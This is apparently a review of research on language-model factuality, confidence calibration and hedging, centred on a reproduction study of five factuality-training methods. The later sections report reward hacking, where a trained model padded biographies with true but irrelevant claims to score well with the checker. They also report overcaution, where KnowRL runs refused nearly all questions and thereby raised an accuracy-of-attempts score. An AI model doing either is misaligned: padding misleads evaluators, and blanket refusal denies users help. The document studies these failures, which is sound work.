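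Discouraging hedges takes useful information away from readers. In the same study, people saw the opening of a chatbot's reply about an obscure capital city and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, but when the reply was hedged, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. Another group, who saw replies whose hedges matched the chatbot's mistakes, made the right decision 97% of the time.

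In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even when the answer had been rejected in its original comparison. The team also found that PPO generally improved accuracy but made the policy's stated confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right.

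One of their remedies gives the reward model extra training, in which high confidence wins on chosen answers and low confidence wins on rejected ones. The other changes the reward during PPO:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 and an answer that scores 1 below average loses 0.8. Both remedies brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy without reducing accuracy overall. But they treat preferred answers as correct. If raters liked the polished answer's claim about road salt, either remedy would encourage the model to sound more certain of it.

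Newer reward models still have this weakness. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on questions it got right. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best of five models scored 0.35 and the worst about 0. Editing the models' activations raised one score from 0.18 to 0.39, but an edit of the same strength cut the best model's score to 0.13, so a developer would have to tune the correction for each reward model.

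Preference training can increase hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used an AI judge's ratings to train a model that describes images. After DPO, the model wrote "appears to be" and similar phrases about twice as often, and "seems to be" about four times as often. These counts don't show whether the model hedged the doubtful claims, but they suggest that whether training encourages or discourages hedging depends on who does the judging.

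A developer can also build preference pairs in which the better answer depends on the question. The pseudonymous blogger kalomaze, in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, did this with questions about researchers. The preferred answer admitted ignorance rather than making up a biography when the person was invented, and answered confidently rather than falsely claiming ignorance when the person was well known. A small addition to Qwen3-8B learned to score these pairs correctly, and its scores then served as the reward for training the model.

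In the first attempts, the model also began to deny knowing real people. The training questions were unevenly split between real and invented researchers, and the reward had no upper limit. When the split was even and the model was rewarded for matching the range of scores that good answers received, it learned to question invented names while still answering about real ones. The post covers one small model and a narrow set of questions, so the method may need more work for other models or questions.

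### Admitting doubt within a long answer

"I don't know" is a suitable answer to a question about one fact, but a biography contains many claims, and a model may have high confidence in some and low confidence in others. Refusing the whole request leaves out the claims it could have got right. Luo and colleagues measured this effect with a score that combines the number of supported claims with their share of all claims. Training Llama-3.1-8B to abstain lowered its average score from 61.5 to 24.2.

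A developer can instead apply the threshold rule to each claim, as Liu and Wang do with a fixed penalty per claim and a threshold of 60%. Luo and colleagues use imitation instead of a reward. They let a reasoning model work through a question and use VeriScore to find the share of supported claims in each step. They then label each step's reliability by that share, for example "reliable" if it is above a cutoff and "unreliable" if it isn't. GPT-5 rewrites the final answer, removing or toning down anything that came from an unreliable step. The model learns to produce both the labelled reasoning and the more cautious answer, so after training it can estimate which steps to trust without a search.

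Training on cautious answers, with labels marking each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score to 71.8. Training on the cautious answers without the labels gave about 67.8, so the labels helped beyond teaching the model to write less. Relabeling unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter. However, VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the results, so some of the improvement may reflect VeriScore's errors.

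Labels on individual steps could also help with mistakes that don't come from ignorance. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied two 4-billion-parameter models. When a model got a fact wrong while reasoning, they asked it about that fact in a separate question. In nearly 70% of these hallucinations, the model then answered correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that a model can often make false claims about things it knows. A model that abstains only on unfamiliar questions would still make these errors.

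## Do these methods work when tested on equal terms?

The teams that design factuality methods usually run the tests too, each with its own starting model, questions and checker. This makes the results hard to compare, and an outsider can't tell whether anyone else would get them. In October 2026, Pratuat Amatya and three colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first independent attempt to rebuild five of these methods and compare them:

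- FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, trains on pairs ranked by factual precision, alongside ordinary pairs about following instructions.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, then trains on those labels.
- KnowRL, by Ren and colleagues, rewards a refusal more than a mistake and less than a correct answer.
- FactGRPO is Amatya's name for the reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which combines precision with relevance.
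- FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes the estimate into the prompt, and trains the model with PPO.

None of the five methods reproduced in full, and none substantially outperformed the untrained model on a common set of tests. But some of the rebuilt versions were trained far less than the originals, so the study is stronger evidence against some published claims than others.

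### Rebuilding each method in its own setup

The team first copied each method's original model, data and tests as closely as it could. The table shows the main results.

| Method and measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: precision on biographies, compared with standard training (points) | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training (%) | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign: combined precision and recall, retrained model (points) | +24.8 | −2.6 |
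| KnowRL: SimpleQA score of the released model (%) | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
| FactGRPO: precision on biographies (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FAITH without its last stage: precision (points) | +1.2 | +0.3 |

In the retest, FLAME kept about half its advantage in precision over standard training but no longer matched it in helpfulness. The remaining advantage came mostly from losing less precision during preference training. FLAME's precision went from 54.6% to 54.2% in that stage, while the standard version's fell from 53.9% to 51.6%. Lin and colleagues had not released their code or reward models, and OpenAI had retired the GPT-4 version they used as a judge, so the retest used replacements, which may explain some of the lower win rate.

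When the team retrained FactAlign, they left out general preference data that the original training had mixed in. The FactAlign paper also reports a small loss (0.4 points) without that data, so the method seems to depend on it. The released FactAlign model did better than the retrained one, beating its starting model by 2.7 points and making 19% fewer unsupported claims.

KnowRL was very sensitive to its settings. The released code sets a learning rate ten times higher than the paper's, and every run that used that rate or skipped the initial supervised stage ended up refusing 97–100% of questions. The reward encourages this on hard questions, because answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being correct is above two-thirds. A run that followed the paper's recipe refused only 0.2% of questions late in training, although refusing would have earned a much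 higher reward.

FactGRPO ran for 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. Its average reward barely rose, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the run is weak evidence of what full training would do.

The team skipped FAITH's last stage, which looks up evidence and corrects the answer, because the necessary data weren't available at the time. The published gain, which averages about 10 points, includes that stage. The rebuilt model almost never refused to answer, even though FAITH's estimator classified 17–56% of the questions, depending on the dataset, as outside the model's knowledge.

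The team wrote to all five papers' authors about differences between the papers and the released material. Only FAITH's authors had replied when the study came out. They supplied the missing data and confirmed that they had lost one of the configuration files.

### A higher score with fewer correct answers

KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, looks like a successful reproduction. The score is the share of attempted questions that the model gets right, so refusals don't count. The counts behind it, for 500 questions, are less impressive:

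| | Starting model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 51 | 465 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Correct, as a share of attempts (%) | 2.0 | 5.7 |

The score nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. KnowRL also gave 407 fewer wrong answers, which benefits anyone who would act on a mistake. But the higher score is not evidence of greater knowledge, and it is based on only 35 attempts.

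FLAME shows the same effect in the common tests, but milder. Of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the untrained model attempted 188 and got 34 right (18.1% of attempts), while FLAME attempted 149 and got 32 right (21.5%).

### One model and one set of tests

For the common tests, the team applied every method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the training data and settings from that method's paper. Meta had already trained this model to follow instructions, so "untrained" here means without factuality training. The team kept the original weights fixed and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights.

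GPT-4o graded short answers to SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and VeriScore checked about 490 biographies and the answers to about 250 other factual requests. The team measured both precision and recall. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target, K, and capped at 1. For biographies, K was 20. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two measures.

In the last two columns of the table, claims earn credit only if an AI judge finds them both supported and relevant to the request.

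| Method | SimpleQA correct (%) | SimpleQA refused (%) | TruthfulQA correct (%) | Claims per biography | Biography precision (%) | Biography F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 27.1 | 28.4 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 29.8 | 23.7 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 30.1 | 0.342 |
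| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.2 | 0.036 |

Only two improvements were statistically significant. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but only because its biographies averaged three words. They contained less than one claim on average, and its F1 score was close to zero.

The other was FactGRPO's F1 score on biographies, which was 0.017 above the untrained model's. This gain depended on the choice of K, which the team had set at the median number of claims in an earlier group of answers. When the team recalculated the median with the final FactGRPO run included, K rose to 23 and the gain was no longer significant. The gain may also have come from the supervised stage rather than the reward. Before the relevance filter, FactGRPO scored 0.394 after that stage and 0.383 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.370 for the untrained model.

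FactGRPO also gave more correct answers on SimpleQA, but it attempted 586 questions instead of 188, which added 18 correct answers and 380 wrong ones.

The large losses on TruthfulQA also came almost entirely from supervised training. FactGRPO had already fallen to 23.6% and FAITH to 16.5% before reinforcement learning began. For every method whose supervised stage the team tested separately, the later stage changed accuracy on short questions by less than one percentage point. The team concludes that it matters little whether a method uses reinforcement learning or a fixed set of preference data. However, the training was so short that neither approach had much chance to outperform the other.

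### What the rewards paid for

A claim can be true but useless to the person who asked. If someone asks why the Mill Lane footbridge is closed, a model could answer that steel corrodes in damp air and that engineers inspect bridges regularly. VeriScore would count both claims as supported.

The team found real cases in its first FactGRPO run. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model wrote a history of the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84. If the model had written only that it had no information, the answer would have contained no claims and scored 0 / (0 + 1) = 0.

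FactGRPO's relevance term is meant to prevent this, but it adds at most 0.1. The team left it out of the first run by mistake, and adding it in a second run made no measurable difference.

The team calls this reward hacking, but its data mainly show that the reward allows it. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36–46% of the biographies from every method that wrote long answers, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. The relevance filter removed 1.1 supported claims from the average FactGRPO biography and 1.4 from the average untrained one. On the general factual requests, FactGRPO did lose slightly more to the filter than the others. Its reward barely rose in training, so it probably had little time to learn reward hacking.

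Longer training gives better evidence. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw the same padding in their own experiments, so they added the relevance term. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on VeriScore for comparison with their all-or-nothing reward, and found that the model added true but irrelevant facts and replaced details with general statements that could hardly be false.

The KnowRL and FAITH rewards have a different problem because they were designed for short questions with a known answer. KnowRL's fact check looks up a Wikipedia page by title, which an open request doesn't supply, and its format points depend on tags that the model didn't produce on such requests, so little discourages a long, inaccurate answer. FAITH's reward model learned to accept any answer contained in the reference answer, so "eight" could earn credit when the reference is "about eight weeks". But the more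 direct cause of FAITH's brevity is supervised training on short reference answers, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. The average stayed there after PPO.

The team also scored each model's answers with each method's reward, usually adjusting for length. FLAME's reward scored FLAME's own answers lower than the untrained model's. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers far higher than the others, but mainly because every other model's answers lacked the required format and automatically got −1.

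### How reliable are the measurements?

The choice of measurement often changed the scores more than the choice of method did. Counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on other factual requests, excluding FAITH's very short answers. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points, because Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search did. The switch to Wikipedia also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

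Smaller decisions mattered too:

- Raising K from 5 to 29, the range that different groups of models produced, lowered the untrained model's F1 on biographies from 0.442 to 0.331 for exactly the same answers.
- VeriScore extracted the same list of claims twice for fewer than half of the answers.
- FAITH's precision on general factual requests was 10.1% if answers with no claims counted as zero, and 78.1% if the team left them out.
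- Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA.

VeriScore sometimes counted the same fact more than once. In one biography, it gave separate credit for two nearly identical claims that the woman was a community leader. It also counted bare song titles as supported claims in another biography.

To see how often VeriScore was right, two authors labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They judged support only from the evidence they were given, and marked a claim as undecided if the evidence didn't settle it. For the comparison, undecided claims counted as unsupported. The two authors agreed on 78% of the claims. On those claims, VeriScore was right 97% of the time when it accepted a claim but only 65% of the time when it rejected one.

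So about a third of the rejected claims had support in the evidence. If the same rates applied to all of the untrained model's biographies, the average biography would have about 17 supported claims out of 28, not 12. This estimate is rough because the sample deliberately included equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and claims that both annotators agree on are probably easier than most.

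Such errors matter even more when the checker provides the reward, as the BALTO experiment with corrupted labels showed.

The relevance judge had a similar weakness. It was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but 55% of those it removed, so the filter overstates how much of the text was irrelevant.

### What the study leaves open

The common tests used one model with 8 billion parameters, small adapters and a single training run per method. The reduced training matters most for FactGRPO. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained all of the model's weights for roughly 3,700 steps on 40 high-end GPUs, while the common tests trained an adapter for 400 steps on two or three GPUs. FLAME was also at a disadvantage, because it is supposed to learn from the model's own answers but its supervised stage in these tests used answers written by Llama-2 70B.

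Other teams have tested claim-level rewards with different budgets and models, usually as a baseline for their own methods, and their results disagree sharply. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a VeriScore reward raised the share of correct claims by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 19 for Qwen3-4B. They used a different checker for evaluation than for training, so the gains were not just the result of the models adapting to VeriScore's peculiarities. But Luo and colleagues found that a similar reward raised Qwen3-8B's precision by only 0.1 points.

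Even on biographies alone, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that precision rose from 23.8% to 48.3%, while Luo and colleagues found that it fell from 30.7% to 29.7%, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the difference. The teams used different checkers and training procedures, and neither had much reason to tune a rival's reward carefully.

Luo and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported a 23-point gain in precision. In Luo's test, precision stayed at 63% while recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6%, so the overall score improved because the answers included more correct facts. However, Luo and colleagues had first given the model supervised training in how to reason. The supervised stage accounted for nearly 11 of the 23 points in Chen and Kulikov's experiment, so Luo's starting point may already have included some of the gain.

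Tests on larger models are scarce. Luo and colleagues found a 2.2-point gain in precision with Qwen3-14B. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports that a reward based on FActScore, an older checker, raised another 14-billion-parameter model's precision on biographies from 48.7% to 57.6%. But on longer factual questions, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers only 29.6% of the time. That reward was similar to the five methods but simpler, with no relevance term. The largest test of any of the five methods is the 70-billion-parameter rebuild of FLAME, which also improved precision but made answers less helpful.

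The tests therefore neither confirm nor rule out FactGRPO's claimed gains of 23 points in precision and 23% more supported claims with no loss of helpfulness. The same is true of FAITH's 10-point gain with its evidence stage, and of most of FactAlign's published improvement when training includes the general preference data. FLAME's claim that it does not reduce helpfulness is more doubtful, because the rebuild used a model of the original size. The claim could still be true, since the rebuild used substitute reward models. KnowRL's published score was reproduced, but a model can achieve it by refusing nearly everything.
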